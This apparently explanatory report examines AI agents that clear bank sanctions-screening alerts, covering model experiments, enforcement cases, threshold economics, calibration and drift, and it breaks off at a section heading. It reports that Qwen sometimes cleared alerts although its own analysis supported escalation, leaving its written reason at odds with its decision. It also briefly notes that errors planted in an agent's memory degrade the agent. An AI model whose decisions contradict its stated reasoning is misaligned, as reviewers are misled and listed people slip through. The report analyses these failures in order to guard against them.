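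Most of DeepSeek's errors involved dates. Of its 21 wrong clearances, 20 were of customers with a small discrepancy, which it usually treated as a conflict although under the policy it was not one. In Mr Volkenov's case, this error means clearing a customer born on 3 April 1968 because the date on the list is 4 March 1968.

Smith and colleagues found the same weakness with different models and real records. A date or identity number that was off by one could lead a model to decide that two records described different people. Smith and colleagues suggest that the models may have given small inconsistencies too much weight because the instructions told them to look for conflicts. Clearer instructions may not be enough, since DeepSeek still made the mistake when Huyut's policy listed the tolerated discrepancies.

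The models classified the birth date correctly in 98.3% to 98.5% of alerts and got it wrong in about one in 60. Ordinary software makes this comparison without error.

Other facts can also look like conflicts when they have simply changed over time. OpenSanctions' *How LLMs are changing screening* (2026) reports that models struggled with the idea that a minister of defence could later become prime minister, because the jobs are so different. A sanctions list may well give an old post while the bank's file gives the current one. OpenSanctions has one model propose a decision and a second look for reasons to distrust it, and sends the possible match to a person if they disagree.

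The same attention to detail is often useful. OpenSanctions describes two Austrian records with a similarity score of 0.97, one for a deputy councillor in the village of Schlins and the other for a deputy councillor in the village of Schruns. The model correctly kept the two people apart. But a model has to know which small differences matter, and it can mistake two people for one or one person for two.

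### Variant names read as different names

Gemma made 11 of its 17 wrong clearances because it treated a name as different from every name in the entry, typically when the words were in another order ("Valkenov Dmitri" for Dmitri Valkenov) or contained a typing error. Under the policy's explicit rules, both kinds of variation count as the same name.

This weakness has the same cause as Gemma's greatest strength. Gemma escalated only seven innocent customers because it would treat a similar-looking family name as a different name. The policy rule never made that judgement, so it could not make the same mistake.

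Matching is harder when the names are in different scripts. Smith and colleagues list transliteration between Arabic, Cyrillic and Latin letters as one of the two main causes of missed matches. In *Same Entity, Different Script*, Gopal, Pravin and colleagues (2026) collected 601 pairs of names from Wikidata, a public database. Each pair linked a person's usual name with an alias, birth name, pseudonym or nickname. Every name was available in both Latin letters and Devanagari, the script of Hindi and Marathi. The researchers asked models whether the two names in a pair belonged to the same person, changing only the script.

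When asked in Marathi, Qwen2.5-7B accepted 35.1% of the true pairs in Latin letters but only 8.5% in Devanagari. It correctly rejected more than 99% of the false pairs in both scripts. In a second test, with 374 pairs in Malayalam, a language of southern India, it accepted 48.8% in Latin letters and 5.3% in Malayalam script. The important result is how much the model's answers changed when only the script changed. These figures are not miss rates for sanctions screening, because the model had no birth dates and many pseudonyms have nothing in common with the person's real name.

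Gopal and colleagues also measured the difference between the model's scores for "yes" and "no" on each pair of names. In the Malayalam test, the scores favored "yes" more strongly for a randomly chosen true pair than for a randomly chosen false pair about 92.5% of the time, even though the model answered "no" to nearly all of both. The scores contained useful information about which names matched, but the threshold for answering "yes" was far too high.

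Adding a fixed amount to the score for "yes" corrected much of this. On 120 Devanagari pairs set aside for testing, the share of true pairs accepted rose from 5.8% to 80.8%, while wrong acceptances rose from 0.8% to 5.0%. Some of the difference between scripts remained because the model also ranked the pairs less accurately in Devanagari. A bank that receives only "same" or "different" from its agent cannot see these scores, so it cannot tell a confident rejection from a marginal one.

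Converting names into Latin letters first did not reliably help. Gopal and colleagues tried five automatic methods, which produced the usual Latin spelling for fewer than 5% of names. When they supplied the usual spelling instead, the model performed as well as it did on the original Latin names. This suggests that good aliases in a list entry may help a screening agent more than automatic transliteration does.

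### Decisions that contradict the reasons

Qwen's most common error was different. In 17 of its 24 wrong clearances, it correctly called the name the same or a variant, found no conflict in the birth date, and then cleared the alert anyway, although it had no grounds under the policy to do so. In Mr Volkenov's case, this would mean answering "variant" for the name, "minor discrepancy" for the birth date and "clear" for the alert.

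The experiment does not explain why Qwen did this, and the error was rare among all its decisions. Across the three models, 98.6% to 100% of decisions followed from the model's own assessments. But most alerts concern innocent customers, so an error that is rare across all decisions can still account for most of a model's misses.

An analyst who read only Qwen's written reason would find a correct analysis and might not notice that the decision did not follow from it. Unlike a misread name, this error leaves a contradiction in the record that ordinary software can find. This is one reason Huyut suggests using fixed checks for some parts of the decision.

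### Larger models and models that reason

Huyut tested three mid-sized models with reasoning disabled, so they did not work through the case at length before answering. A larger model or a reasoning model might do better. There appears to be no public test of a leading reasoning model clearing sanctions alerts under a written policy, so the available evidence comes from simpler comparisons.

Smith and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 Pro, with reasoning set to medium, missed 1.3% of the true matches, slightly more than GPT-4o missed without reasoning. The test used only 800 pairs, so GPT-5.2 Pro missed about eight matches, too few to show whether reasoning increased or reduced missed matches.

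A model's size and release date don't reliably predict its miss rate. Claude Opus 4.5, one of the most advanced models in the OpenSanctions test, missed 8% of true matches, while Claude 3 Haiku, a much smaller and older model, missed 0.6%. Haiku missed so few because it declared too many matches, with a precision of 87%. Smith and colleagues find that F1 has risen steadily with newer models, but their table doesn't show a steady fall in misses. The smaller models Allen and Hatfield tested found as many true matches as the larger ones.

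How well a model suits the language may matter more than its size. Mistral-Small and Sarvam-M both have about 24 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, but Sarvam-M's developers adapted it to Indian languages. In Gopal and colleagues' Marathi test, Mistral-Small accepted 40.1% of the true pairs in Latin letters and 14.3% in Devanagari, while Sarvam-M accepted 82.0% and 75.2%. Sarvam-M also accepted many more false pairs, including about a third of those in Devanagari, so part of its advantage comes from being more likely to accept any pair, true or false.

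Reasoning also has practical drawbacks. Huyut had planned to test a fourth model, GLM-5.3, but in a pilot on 150 alerts it returned a usable decision only 59% of the time, because its hidden reasoning used up the space allowed for the answer. Huyut counted unusable answers as escalations, which prevents a failed answer from clearing a listed person but removes much of the saving. Reasoning also takes time, and even without it, the models' median response times ranged from 1.4 to 9.4 seconds when Huyut sent twelve requests at once. The slowest would use nearly all of the ten seconds allowed for an instant payment.

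### Listed people who never raised an alert

All the misses so far occurred after an alert. Huyut counted separately the listed people whom the screening software did not flag at all. There were 200 customers with each form of name, and the table gives the share of them who raised an alert:

| Form of the customer's name | Fuzzy matching | Fuzzy matching and embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly as listed | 100% | 100% |
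| Alias | 100% | 100% |
| Words reordered or dropped | 100% | 100% |
| Typing errors | 99.0% | 99.5% |
| Turkish rendering of a Cyrillic name | 90.5% | 96.0% |
| Turkish spelling of an Arabic-origin name | 69.0% | 74.0% |

Fuzzy matching failed to flag 83 listed people, 62 of whom had Turkish spellings of Arabic-origin names. Gemma then cleared 17 of those who raised an alert, so the screen and the agent together let through 100 of the 1,200, or about 8%. A bank that measured only Gemma's miss rate would see less than 2%. The total depends on Huyut's decision to make the six groups equal in size, and a bank with few Turkish spellings of Arabic-origin names would miss fewer people at the screening stage.

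Embeddings helped a little. An embedding turns a name into a string of numbers so that software can find names that are close in meaning or sound, even when they are spelled differently or written in another script. They worked better for Cyrillic names, perhaps because those entries often include the original spelling. Adding embeddings to the screen flagged 22 more listed people but raised alerts from 5,823 to 7,383, or about 70 extra alerts for each extra person found.

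With this wider screen, the policy rule began to clear some true matches, because it cleared alerts on names with a fuzzy score below 85, including some of the Turkish spellings that only the embeddings had found. The models escalated listed people whom the rule cleared this way, but they wrongly cleared others. On the corrected data, Huyut could not show that the models escalated more listed people than the rule did. Even with embeddings, 61 of the 1,200 listed people raised no alert.

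## What has gone wrong when alerts were suppressed or released without review?

Regulators in the United States and the United Kingdom have acted against several firms that dealt with sanctioned parties after suppressing alerts, releasing flagged payments without reviewing them, or leaving alerts in a queue. People reviewed some of the alerts in these cases and still made the wrong decision, so the cases are evidence about human review as well as automation.

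No AI agent appears in the published accounts of these cases. The American cases happened before such agents were on sale, and the recent British ones concern conventional software and human staff. This doesn't show that agents are safe, because enforcement is slow. OFSI penalised Citibank's London branch in August 2026, mostly for breaches in 2022. At that pace, a breach an agent causes this year might not become public until 2030.

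### Backlogs

Payoneer, an online money transmitter in New York, had software that held flagged payments for review but released them unreviewed during backlogs. OFAC (2021) lists these releases among four failures that led to 2,220 apparent violations between 2013 and 2018, which Payoneer settled for $1,385,901.40. Paul, Weiss' *OFAC Enforcement Action against U.S. Payments Company* (2021) gives slightly higher figures, 2,260 violations and about $1.4 million, from an announcement that OFAC later corrected.

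Payoneer's software also missed close spellings of listed names, and it didn't check the codes that identify banks in payment messages, even when the SDN List included them. The company also didn't check whether customers' postal or internet addresses were in sanctioned places such as Crimea. OFAC doesn't say how many violations each of the four failures caused, but 2,201 of the payments were for parties in sanctioned places and only 19 were for parties on the SDN List. Without address checks, many of those 2,201 payments probably never raised an alert, so the automatic releases may explain only a small share of the total.

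An agent might have prevented those releases by working through the alerts before a backlog formed. But the same failure could recur if the firm's software released alerts the agent had not decided in time. When an agent breaks down or returns an unusable answer, the alert should wait for a person, as in Huyut's experiment. An agent's escalations can also pile up for investigators. If new sanctions doubled the invented bank's escalations from 5,000 to 10,000, managers might be tempted to release some unread.

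OFAC advised firms to hold flagged payments until they have been reviewed. The law firm Paul, Weiss interprets this advice as applying to every transaction that screening flags for sanctions reasons. Neither says whether a review by software would count.

A backlog can cause breaches even if the software releases nothing, because customers can keep using their accounts while alerts wait. After Russia invaded Ukraine, alerts at Citibank's London branch piled up at a third level of review, and some waited several weeks. Meanwhile, the branch processed 242 payments, worth about £5.9 million, for 11 companies that a sanctioned Russian owned or controlled. About £4.3 million of this moved within 24 hours of the listing, a period in which OFSI doesn't necessarily expect automated screening to stop a payment. OFSI treated that timing as a strong mitigating factor.

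Citibank made the delays riskier by relaxing its rules. Staff had been required to request a restriction on every account possibly linked to a listed person once the case reached the final decision-makers. In May 2022, the bank temporarily limited this requirement to cases with evidence that a listed person owned at least half of the company. An agent could have helped by collecting ownership records, or by clearing false positives earlier to give staff more time for these cases. But an agent that followed the relaxed rule would have left the same accounts open.

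### Alerts that software closed by mistake

Wrongly closing alerts can also create a backlog, as happened at Vanquis, a British bank that issues credit cards. OFSI's *Report Concerning Breach of Financial Sanctions Regulations* (2025) describes a 2024 fault that caused the bank's automated screening system to close a number of alerts as duplicates when they were not. To correct this, Vanquis generated many alerts for manual screening and moved staff from routine alert review to work on them.

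While those staff were busy, the UK listed a Vanquis customer under its counter-terrorism sanctions. The screening software raised a correct alert at about 08:30 the next morning. At 09:43, the customer withdrew £200 in cash, and four days later they spent £8.99. Nobody reviewed the alert until eight days after the listing, although the bank's target was one day. OFSI had also warned the bank that a suspected customer was about to be listed. OFSI published the breach but did not fine the bank.

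The breach resulted from the delay, and OFSI does not say whether any of the wrongly closed alerts were true matches. Even so, this case most resembles a fault in an AI agent. An analyst who misunderstands duplicates affects only their own alerts, while a fault in an agent can affect every alert it handles. If the invented bank then had to recheck every alert its agent cleared in a year, it would use up all the time the agent had saved.

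An agent might also have prevented the breach by escalating the alert during the 73 minutes before the cash withdrawal, though someone would still have had to restrict the account. Staff who met the one-day target might well have been too late to stop the withdrawal, but they would have stopped the later purchase.

### Customers exempted from review

Sanctions can apply to countries as well as named people, so screening software also searches for words connected with sanctioned countries. At M&I Bank, the word "Persian" in a carpet company's name raised repeated alerts, and in May 2009 the bank put this customer on its false hit list. The company's business was lawful at the time because the United States allowed imports of Iranian carpets under a general licence, a standing permission that requires no separate application.

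OFAC revoked that licence in September 2010, but M&I left the company on the list. Between February and March 2011, M&I sent six transfers, totalling $67,357, to pay for Iranian carpets. According to OFAC's *Enforcement Information for October 21, 2015* (2015), another bank stopped the first transfer and asked about it. An M&I employee then learned that the money was for Iranian goods but did not tell the compliance department, and M&I processed five more transfers. OFAC issued a formal finding of violation, without a fine, against BMO Harris, formed when M&I merged with another bank.

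On the Export Law Blog, Clif Burns argues that the false hit list was not to blame. He says the company was still a false hit because it was never on the SDN List, and that the bank's mistake was failing to review the transaction. Burns is right that a payment can be unlawful even if the company is not on the list. But the alerts M&I suppressed were about Iran, and the company did trade with Iran. The bank dismissed an accurate warning because the trade was legal at the time, and it kept suppressing the warning after the trade became illegal.

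An agent that reviewed each payment from scratch could have recognised a purchase of Iranian carpets, but it would have stopped the payment only if its instructions included the change in the law. With instructions from 2009, it would have cleared all six transfers and given a plausible reason each time. It might have done better than the M&I employee after the other bank's question, because M&I could have programmed it to send any evidence of trade with Iran straight to the compliance department.

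Two weeks after the M&I announcement, OFAC published a similar case, which Banco do Brasil's New York branch settled for $139,500. The customer was Isfahan Internacional Importadora, a Brazilian company whose name includes that of an Iranian city. After repeated alerts, the branch put the company on what it called a "Good Guy Exception List". It relied on the company's spoken assurance to the bank in Brazil that it did not trade with Iran. Seven payments followed that were at least partly for Iranian goods, as described in OFAC's *Enforcement Information for November 4, 2015* (2015):

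| Payments | Total | How they got through |
|---|---|---|
| Three, October 2010 to February 2011 | $70,244.61 | The list cleared all three alerts |
| One, October 2011 | $27,364.14 | The list cleared the alert, but another US bank later rejected the payment |
| Three, November 2011 to June 2012 | $94,714.28 | The list cleared one alert, and staff released the other two payments |

The other US bank had asked to see the invoice for the October 2011 payment. Banco do Brasil's compliance staff could not read their copy properly, but they concluded that it did not refer to Iran and passed it on. The other bank found references to Iran on it and rejected the payment. Even then, Banco do Brasil kept the customer on its list.

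People reviewed two of the seven payments before release, and wrongly released both without asking for more information. The software had stopped these two later payments because the customer's address differed from the one on the list. Two analysts and a senior compliance officer released one of them, relying on the earlier reading of the illegible invoice. Two compliance employees released the other after deciding that only the word "Isfahan" had stopped it.

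An agent that reuses earlier decisions, as ARIA does with experts' answers at TikTok Pay, could make the same mistake. In this case, a stored answer of "no connection with Iran" would have been wrong from the start. But an agent could also have reread the whole file for each payment, including the other bank's rejection, and requested a legible invoice, if it had access to the file and instructions to ask for missing evidence rather than guess.

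### OFAC's advice on false hit lists

OFAC issued its *False Hit Lists Guidance* on the same day as the M&I decision. It describes these lists as covering parties that a firm has cleared after a thorough review, a standard that Banco do Brasil's reliance on a spoken assurance would hardly meet. OFAC then suggests four measures for keeping a list accurate:

1. Sanctions compliance staff help to write the rules for the list and oversee it, including through periodic reviews.
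2. When OFAC adds or changes an SDN entry that resembles a party on the false hit list, the software does not automatically suppress the resulting alert.
3. The firm amends its list when sanctions programmes change, for example when OFAC revokes a general licence or introduces a new prohibition.
4. When a direct customer's details change in a meaningful way, such as their ownership, business, address or date of birth, the firm reviews that customer's place on the list.

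Amending the list after the licence ended would have prevented M&I's violations. Reviewing entries when details change should have helped at Banco do Brasil, where the new address stopped two payments. But such a review works only if the reviewers question the original decision.

Mr Volkenov's case shows why changes to the SDN List matter. The analyst cleared him because he was born in 1991 and the listed Dmitri Valkenov in 1968. Suppose OFAC later lists another man, Dmitry Volkenov, born in 1991. If the bank's false hit list stores only the customer's name, the software will suppress the new alert, which may well be a true match. The bank can avoid this by recording which list entry it compared him with and suppressing only repeat alerts for that pair. It also has to reopen the decision if OFAC amends the old entry, for example by adding a second birth date.

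A customer's recorded date of birth can change when a bank corrects an error. If a clerk had typed 1991 by mistake and the bank changed it to 1968, the bank would no longer have a reason to clear Mr Volkenov. The Export Law Blog overlooks such corrections when it mocks OFAC for including a changed date of birth, on the grounds that nobody can change when they were born.

An agent that compares the current records for every alert doesn't need a false hit list and would see the new entry or the corrected date. The bank loses this advantage over suppression if, to save money, it stores the agent's clearances and applies them to later alerts.

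### A list of "low-risk" customers

Habib Bank, Pakistan's largest, also kept a "good guy" list at its New York branch. The list contained customers who supposedly presented a low risk of illicit transactions, whereas the M&I and Banco do Brasil lists exempted customers who had raised repeated alerts. New York's Department of Financial Services alleged that the branch used the list to let through at least $250 million in transactions without screening. According to Clifford Chance's *Habib Bank to pay $225m fine and close its New York branch* (2017), these included transactions by an identified terrorist and an international arms dealer.

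In September 2017, Habib agreed to pay $225 million and give up its New York licence, according to an update to Paul, Weiss' *New York DFS Pursues $630 Million Fine Against Bank* (2017). The penalty was not for the list alone, as American Banker's *Pakistan’s top bank to pay $225 million, end U.S. operations* reports that the regulator also found inadequate controls against money laundering on billions of dollars of business with a Saudi bank.

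Habib disputed some of the alleged matches. The regulator had attributed transactions to Tariq Aziz, a former deputy prime minister of Iraq, and to an Iranian tanker company, Al-Ameen. As The Express Tribune reported, the head of Habib's legal department told Pakistani senators that Pakistani individuals had made both transactions. That may be true, since different people often share a name, but the bank could have established this before the money moved if it had screened the payments and compared the details.

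An agent could do that comparison. Given Tariq Aziz's birth date and nationality, it could have distinguished the Iraqi politician from a Pakistani customer with the same name. But it would repeat Habib's mistake if the bank told it to close alerts because a customer was rated low-risk, without comparing the customer with the list entry.

### The second chance that a PEP alert gives

Bank of Scotland's sanctions screening missed a sanctioned customer, but a PEP alert flagged the customer. The name on the customer's passport had one changed letter and one extra letter in the forename, no middle name, and one changed letter in the surname. BCLP's *New OFSI Decision gives best guidance yet on sanctions due diligence* (2026) says the bank discovered the breaches through that alert and the manual review that followed, but OFSI's penalty notice gives a less reassuring account.

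The alert appeared on 7 February 2023, but no one began reviewing it until 20 February. The reviewer searched for adverse media and found that the customer had been under both UK and EU sanctions. The EU had lifted its sanctions, and the reviewer wrongly concluded that the UK had too. The bank's instructions did not explicitly require staff to send every possible sanctions connection to a sanctions team, and the account stayed open. The bank restricted the account on 24 February, after an internal investigation of a related account.

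Most of the harm came after the review. The customer received £76,000, £75,000 of it between 20 and 24 February. OFSI imposed a penalty of £160,000 in November 2025 and announced it the following January. The penalty would have been £320,000 if the bank had not reported the breaches voluntarily.

If a bank lets an agent close PEP alerts because they seem low-risk, it can lose this second chance of finding a sanctioned customer. The danger depends on why the agent closes the alert. An agent can reasonably close one because the customer and the politician are different people. But Bank of Scotland's customer did match the PEP entry, so closing that alert because the customer had a British passport or a small balance would have discarded a correct warning.

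A bank can reduce this danger by having the agent compare every spelling in the PEP entry with the sanctions lists before it closes the alert. OFSI criticised Bank of Scotland because its PEP list already contained the variant spelling but its sanctions screening did not use it.

An agent might have prevented the breaches at Bank of Scotland by acting faster. The first payment went through on 8 February, so a correct escalation on the day of the alert could have stopped all 24 payments. But an agent could also have repeated the reviewer's mistake, since OpenSanctions found that models struggle with facts that change over time. A news article about the EU's decision could mislead a model as easily as a person, so the agent should check the current UK list rather than infer a customer's status from the news.

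After the case, OFSI advised that front-line teams should know when to escalate, whom to contact and how, "not just that they 'should escalate'". At Citibank, staff sent a concern about a payment sender's ownership to the wrong team, nobody redirected it, and the case was closed without action. An agent configured with the wrong destination would misdirect every such case.

### Wrong decisions by alert handlers

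Nine of the 970 payments for which OFSI penalised Citibank's London branch went through because a person handling an alert made the wrong decision. They were worth about £500,000, out of a total of £19.7 million. The largest of the nine came from a Russian bank that the UK sanctioned the next day. Staff dealt correctly with several alerts on the payment, but months later the person handling the last one mistook the Russian bank for the recipient and rejected the payment, which sent the money back to the sanctioned bank.

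Rejecting a payment is therefore not always safe. An agent could confuse the sender and recipient in the same way, especially if it had only a short extract from the payment message. Ordinary software could prevent the mistake by checking which field contains the listed party's name before anyone returns the money.

Many of Citibank's other breaches produced no alert to review. The UK list named the shipping company Sovcomflot, while the bank's records said "PAO Sovcomflot", using a Russian corporate prefix similar to "plc". The screening software treated the two names as different, and the branch processed 328 transactions, worth about £5.4 million, for companies that Sovcomflot owned or controlled. In another OFSI finding, software screened 19 payments and then added sanctioned Russian banks to their routes. Allen and Hatfield's results suggest that language models are good at recognising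 when two company names differ only by a prefix, but an agent that only cleared alerts would not have seen either problem.

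## How does a safe clearing threshold become unsafe?

M&I Bank's exemption for its carpet customer did no harm until the law changed. It then let through six prohibited payments, although nobody had touched the setting. A clearing threshold, below which an agent closes alerts without review, can fail in the same way, because the lists, the customers and the model keep changing after the bank has tested and chosen it.

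### What the threshold balances

Each time a bank closes an alert without review, it saves the cost of the review but risks missing a true match that the reviewer would have caught. Let p be the probability that the alert is a true match, and h the share of true matches that reviewers catch. Closing without review is cheaper when:

p × h × cost of a miss < cost of a review

Suppose a review costs $5 and a miss costs $500,000 (both invented), and reviewers catch every true match, so h is 1. Dividing 5 by 500,000 gives a threshold of 1 in 100,000. If reviewers catch only half of the true matches, the threshold rises to 1 in 50,000. Under this formula, a bank with careless reviewers can therefore close more alerts unread, though it might do better to train the reviewers.

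The invented bank's agent cleared 95,000 alerts, two of which were true matches:

| | Miss costs $500,000 | Miss costs $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of reviewing all 95,000 | $475,000 | $475,000 |
| Cost of the two misses | $1,000,000 | $200,000 |
| Share of true matches reviewers must catch for review to pay | More than 47.5% | Review never pays |

The bank could also review only some of the cleared alerts. Suppose both misses were among 5,000 alerts with small date discrepancies, which DeepSeek often misread in Huyut's test. The risk in that group would be 1 in 2,500, compared with the average of 1 in 47,500. Reviewing the group would cost $25,000 and could prevent $1 million in losses.

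The answer also depends on how long a review takes. If an analyst needs two minutes instead of ten to check an agent's recommendation, the cost per review might fall from $5 to $1. Reviewing all 95,000 would then cost $95,000, which is worthwhile if reviewers catch more than 9.5% of the true matches. An agent that speeds up reviews therefore weakens the case for skipping them, unless the faster reviews catch far fewer matches.

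### What the calculation leaves out

The formula treats a breach as an expense, but sanctions law doesn't excuse a breach on the grounds that preventing it would have cost more. OFAC expects firms to develop risk-based controls, so a bank can reasonably use the calculation to decide where its reviewers should spend their time, though the calculation would be a poor defence for a payment to a listed person.

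The cost of a miss is also hard to estimate, and past penalties are a bad guide. Bank of Scotland paid £160,000 over one customer, Vanquis paid nothing, and Payoneer's settlement came to about $624 per apparent violation. If a miss cost $624, the threshold would be about 1 in 125. Only 1 in 1,000 of the invented bank's alerts is a true match, so it could then clear every alert without review.

A bank usually pays a penalty only if somebody discovers the breach. Managers who expected a regulator to find one miss in five might enter $100,000 in the formula instead of $500,000, and reviewing the cleared alerts would no longer seem worthwhile. But a payment that helps fund a weapons programme does the same harm whether or not anyone discovers it. The bank's costs don't include that harm, because it falls on people outside the bank. They also don't include the inconvenience to innocent customers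 whose payments wait for a review, and counting that would favour reviewing less.

The formula also counts each miss separately. An agent that misreads a listed person's name once will probably misread it again, so one error can lead to a series of illegal payments.

### Why a stated confidence may not be a probability

To apply a threshold of 1 in 100,000, the bank needs a calibrated estimate of p. If the estimates are calibrated, about 1 in 100,000 of the alerts rated at 1 in 100,000 will be true matches.

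A similarity score measures how alike two names are, not how likely they are to belong to the same person. Mr Volkenov's name scored 87%, but the chance that he was the listed man was tiny. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) draws the same distinction for its own record-matching program, which returns a similarity score. It also finds that another program's probabilities understated that program's accuracy on names in different scripts.

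A bank could ask a language model how confident it is, but the confidence it reports is often inaccurate. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models general questions. Most of the models were released in 2024 or 2025. On average, they reported 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. The gap was larger on hard questions. When the models had to guess a person's age at death to within a year, they reported 34.2% confidence, but the true probability was 9.6%. On easy questions they tended to be underconfident. An agent with the same pattern would send easy alerts for needless review and clear hard ones too confidently.

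Models also round their answers. In the age-at-death test, about 91% of answers from ordinary chat models and 61% of those from reasoning models were round numbers. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites earlier research in which models mostly stated confidence between 80% and 100%, in multiples of five. On that scale, the smallest doubt above zero that a model can express is 5%, which is 5,000 times the threshold. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with three to nine billion parameters stated near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were right.

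Training a model specifically to match records gives better scores, though still not good enough. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Model-Based Entity Matching* (Kamsteeg, Cardenas-Cartagena and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of RoBERTa, a small, older language model, trained to match records of products, academic papers, songs and companies. Nearly all its scores were close to 0 or 1. The researchers grouped the predictions by score and compared each group's average score with its actual share of matches. The average gap ranged from 0.4 to 5.5 percentage points. A standard correction, which makes all the scores more or less extreme, reduced this gap by at most 24%.

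Even an average error of 0.4 percentage points is about 400 times as large as 1 in 100,000. The lowest scores may not be that inaccurate, but the test could not have shown that they were accurate, because the largest test set contained 22,503 pairs, too few to check a rate that low.

A bank can avoid false precision by sorting alerts into a few groups and measuring how many true matches each contains. ARIA, the agent at TikTok Pay, rates its confidence only as high, moderate or low. If the rating is moderate or low, ARIA asks an expert, unless it has reached its limit on questions. The bank would still need to measure how many true matches were missed in the high-confidence group, and do so again when the alerts or the model change.

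### When different alerts reach the agent

New list entries can make an old estimate of p too low. Suppose governments list so many people that true matches become five times as common in the bank's queue. An alert with the same evidence as before is then about five times as likely to be a true match. If a model trained before the change still rates it at 1 in 100,000, the true probability is about 1 in 20,000. LexisNexis Risk Solutions noted in a 2026 article that a single listing can also greatly increase the number of entities a firm has to screen, because sanctions cover others linked through ownership or control.

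A change in customer records can do more damage, even if the bank keeps the same agent, policy and threshold. Suppose the bank moves its files to new software that fills every missing birth date with 1 January 1900. Huyut's policy rule escalated an alert when there was no birth date to compare. Now the placeholder would conflict with the birth date on the list, and the rule would clear the alert. A language-model agent might well do the same.

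An agent's miss rate can rise when a bank enters a new market, because the mix of customers changes. Suppose an agent misses 1% of true matches whose names were originally in Latin letters and 10% of those with transliterated names. If a tenth of the true matches have transliterated names, the overall miss rate is 1.9%. If the bank expands in the Gulf and that share rises to half, the miss rate becomes 5.5%. The bank might not notice this from its ordinary queue, because nearly all the pairs there are false and the agent may still reject them as well as before. In Gopal and colleagues' tests, changing the script hardly affected how well Qwen2.5-7B rejected false pairs.

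Improving the screening software can make the next step less safe. In Huyut's test, embeddings flagged 22 more listed people, but the policy rule escalated only two of them. The minimum spelling score it required for escalation had been harmless until the screen began to raise alerts that scored below it.

### When the agent itself changes

Many firms use models hosted by a provider, which can change them without notice. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues spent more than four months monitoring 189 endpoints, the online connections through which customers use a model. Every hour they sent each endpoint the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities the model gave to possible first words of its reply. A lasting shift in those probabilities suggested that something had changed.

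They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Of these, 34 involved open-weight models, and none were on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Two of the providers they contacted refused to give details, though one of them said it made changes regularly. Nobody confirmed the changes, and the method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware or show whether the answers got worse. A bank can avoid this problem by running an open-weight model on its own computers, but not by using the same model through a provider.

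A model can change substantially while keeping the same name. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared GPT-5's responses to simulated users with delusional ideas in August and October 2025. In August, harmful behaviour was about ten times as common as helpful behaviour, and by October the ratio had reversed. The change was an improvement, and the study covered conversations, not name matching, but a safety test from August would have been a poor guide to the model's behaviour in October.

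An announced upgrade can also invalidate the bank's threshold. *Position* (2026), a paper on making models more consistent, reports that calibration can worsen after reinforcement learning, a common stage of training. A newer model might match names better but give less reliable confidence scores.

The language of the instructions also matters. Gopal and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B about the same pairs of Devanagari names, and it accepted 8.5% of the true pairs when the prompt was in Marathi and 28.2% when it was in English. A bank that translated its prompt for a local office could therefore change its miss rate without changing the policy.

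Another setting is whether the model reasons before it answers. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained a reasoning model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. With reasoning on, its answers to questions about self-interested behaviour barely changed until 90% of the training advice was harmful, whereas with reasoning off they got steadily worse as the harmful share rose. This suggests a risk for a bank that tests an agent with reasoning on and then turns it off to meet the ten-second limit for instant payments, although Kaplan did not test name matching.

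### Thresholds raised to clear a backlog

Managers may also raise the threshold deliberately when they have too few staff. *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, 2018) describes a similar practice in transaction monitoring at U.S. Bank between 2009 and 2014. The bank limited the number of alerts to what its staff could handle. When it tested transactions outside the limits, it regularly found that it should have reported more than 25% of them as suspicious, and in some tests as many as 80%. Employees asked for more resources and lower thresholds, but the bank instead stopped the tests and concealed the practice from its regulator. Its parent company agreed to pay $528 million for this and other failures.

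Sanctions alerts contain far fewer true matches, so those percentages would not apply to them, but the temptation is the same. Suppose the invented bank raised its clearing threshold from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 during a backlog. For each of the riskiest alerts it closed, it would accept an expected loss of $500 to avoid a $5 review. Even if overtime raised the cost of a review to $25, the threshold should rise only to 1 in 20,000.

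### Past mistakes used as examples

An agent's errors can also end up in its training data. If the invented bank trains its next model on a year of decisions, the two wrong clearances become examples of safe alerts. The agent already catches the other 98 true matches, so training on them doesn't teach it to find the kind it misses.

An agent can repeat errors without retraining if it stores past cases or lessons from them. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025), researchers put errors into a driving agent's stored examples, and its performance dropped rapidly within 500 tasks.

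An agent may relearn a wrong rule after staff delete it. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes how a wrong rule influences an agent's actions, and the agent later derives the same rule from the record of those actions. In screening, an agent might learn that a reversed name belongs to a different person and clear "Valkenov Dmitri" for that reason. If staff deleted the rule but kept the clearance as a precedent, the agent could infer the rule again.

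Wang and colleagues tested agents on household, shopping and science tasks. In most tests, agents did best when they kept records of past tasks but worked out new rules each time and then discarded them. With one model, this approach succeeded on 96.0% of household tasks, compared with 84.7% for an agent that stored its rules. Later rules resembled earlier ones in a way that fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. Discarding the rules doesn't remove any errors in the records.

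### Three times as many misses

Suppose one of these changes causes the invented bank's agent to clear four more true matches a year, while its other decisions stay the same:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| True matches cleared | 2 | 6 |
| Miss rate | 2% | 6% |
| Alerts closed without review | 95.000% | 95.004% |
| Agreement with a perfect reviewer | 95.096% | 95.092% |
| Cost of misses at $500,000 each | $1 million | $3 million |
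| Share reviewers must catch for review to pay | 47.5% | 15.8% |

Misses have tripled, but the closure and agreement rates have each moved by 0.004 percentage points. Ordinary monthly variation would hide a change that small.

The right decision about review has also changed. If the bank's reviewers catch 40% of true matches, reviewing every cleared alert before the change would have cost $475,000 and prevented $400,000 in losses. After the change, it would prevent $1.2 million. A bank that had rightly decided against review would now lose money by sticking to that decision, and would see no reason in its usual reports to reconsider.

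### Controlling changes

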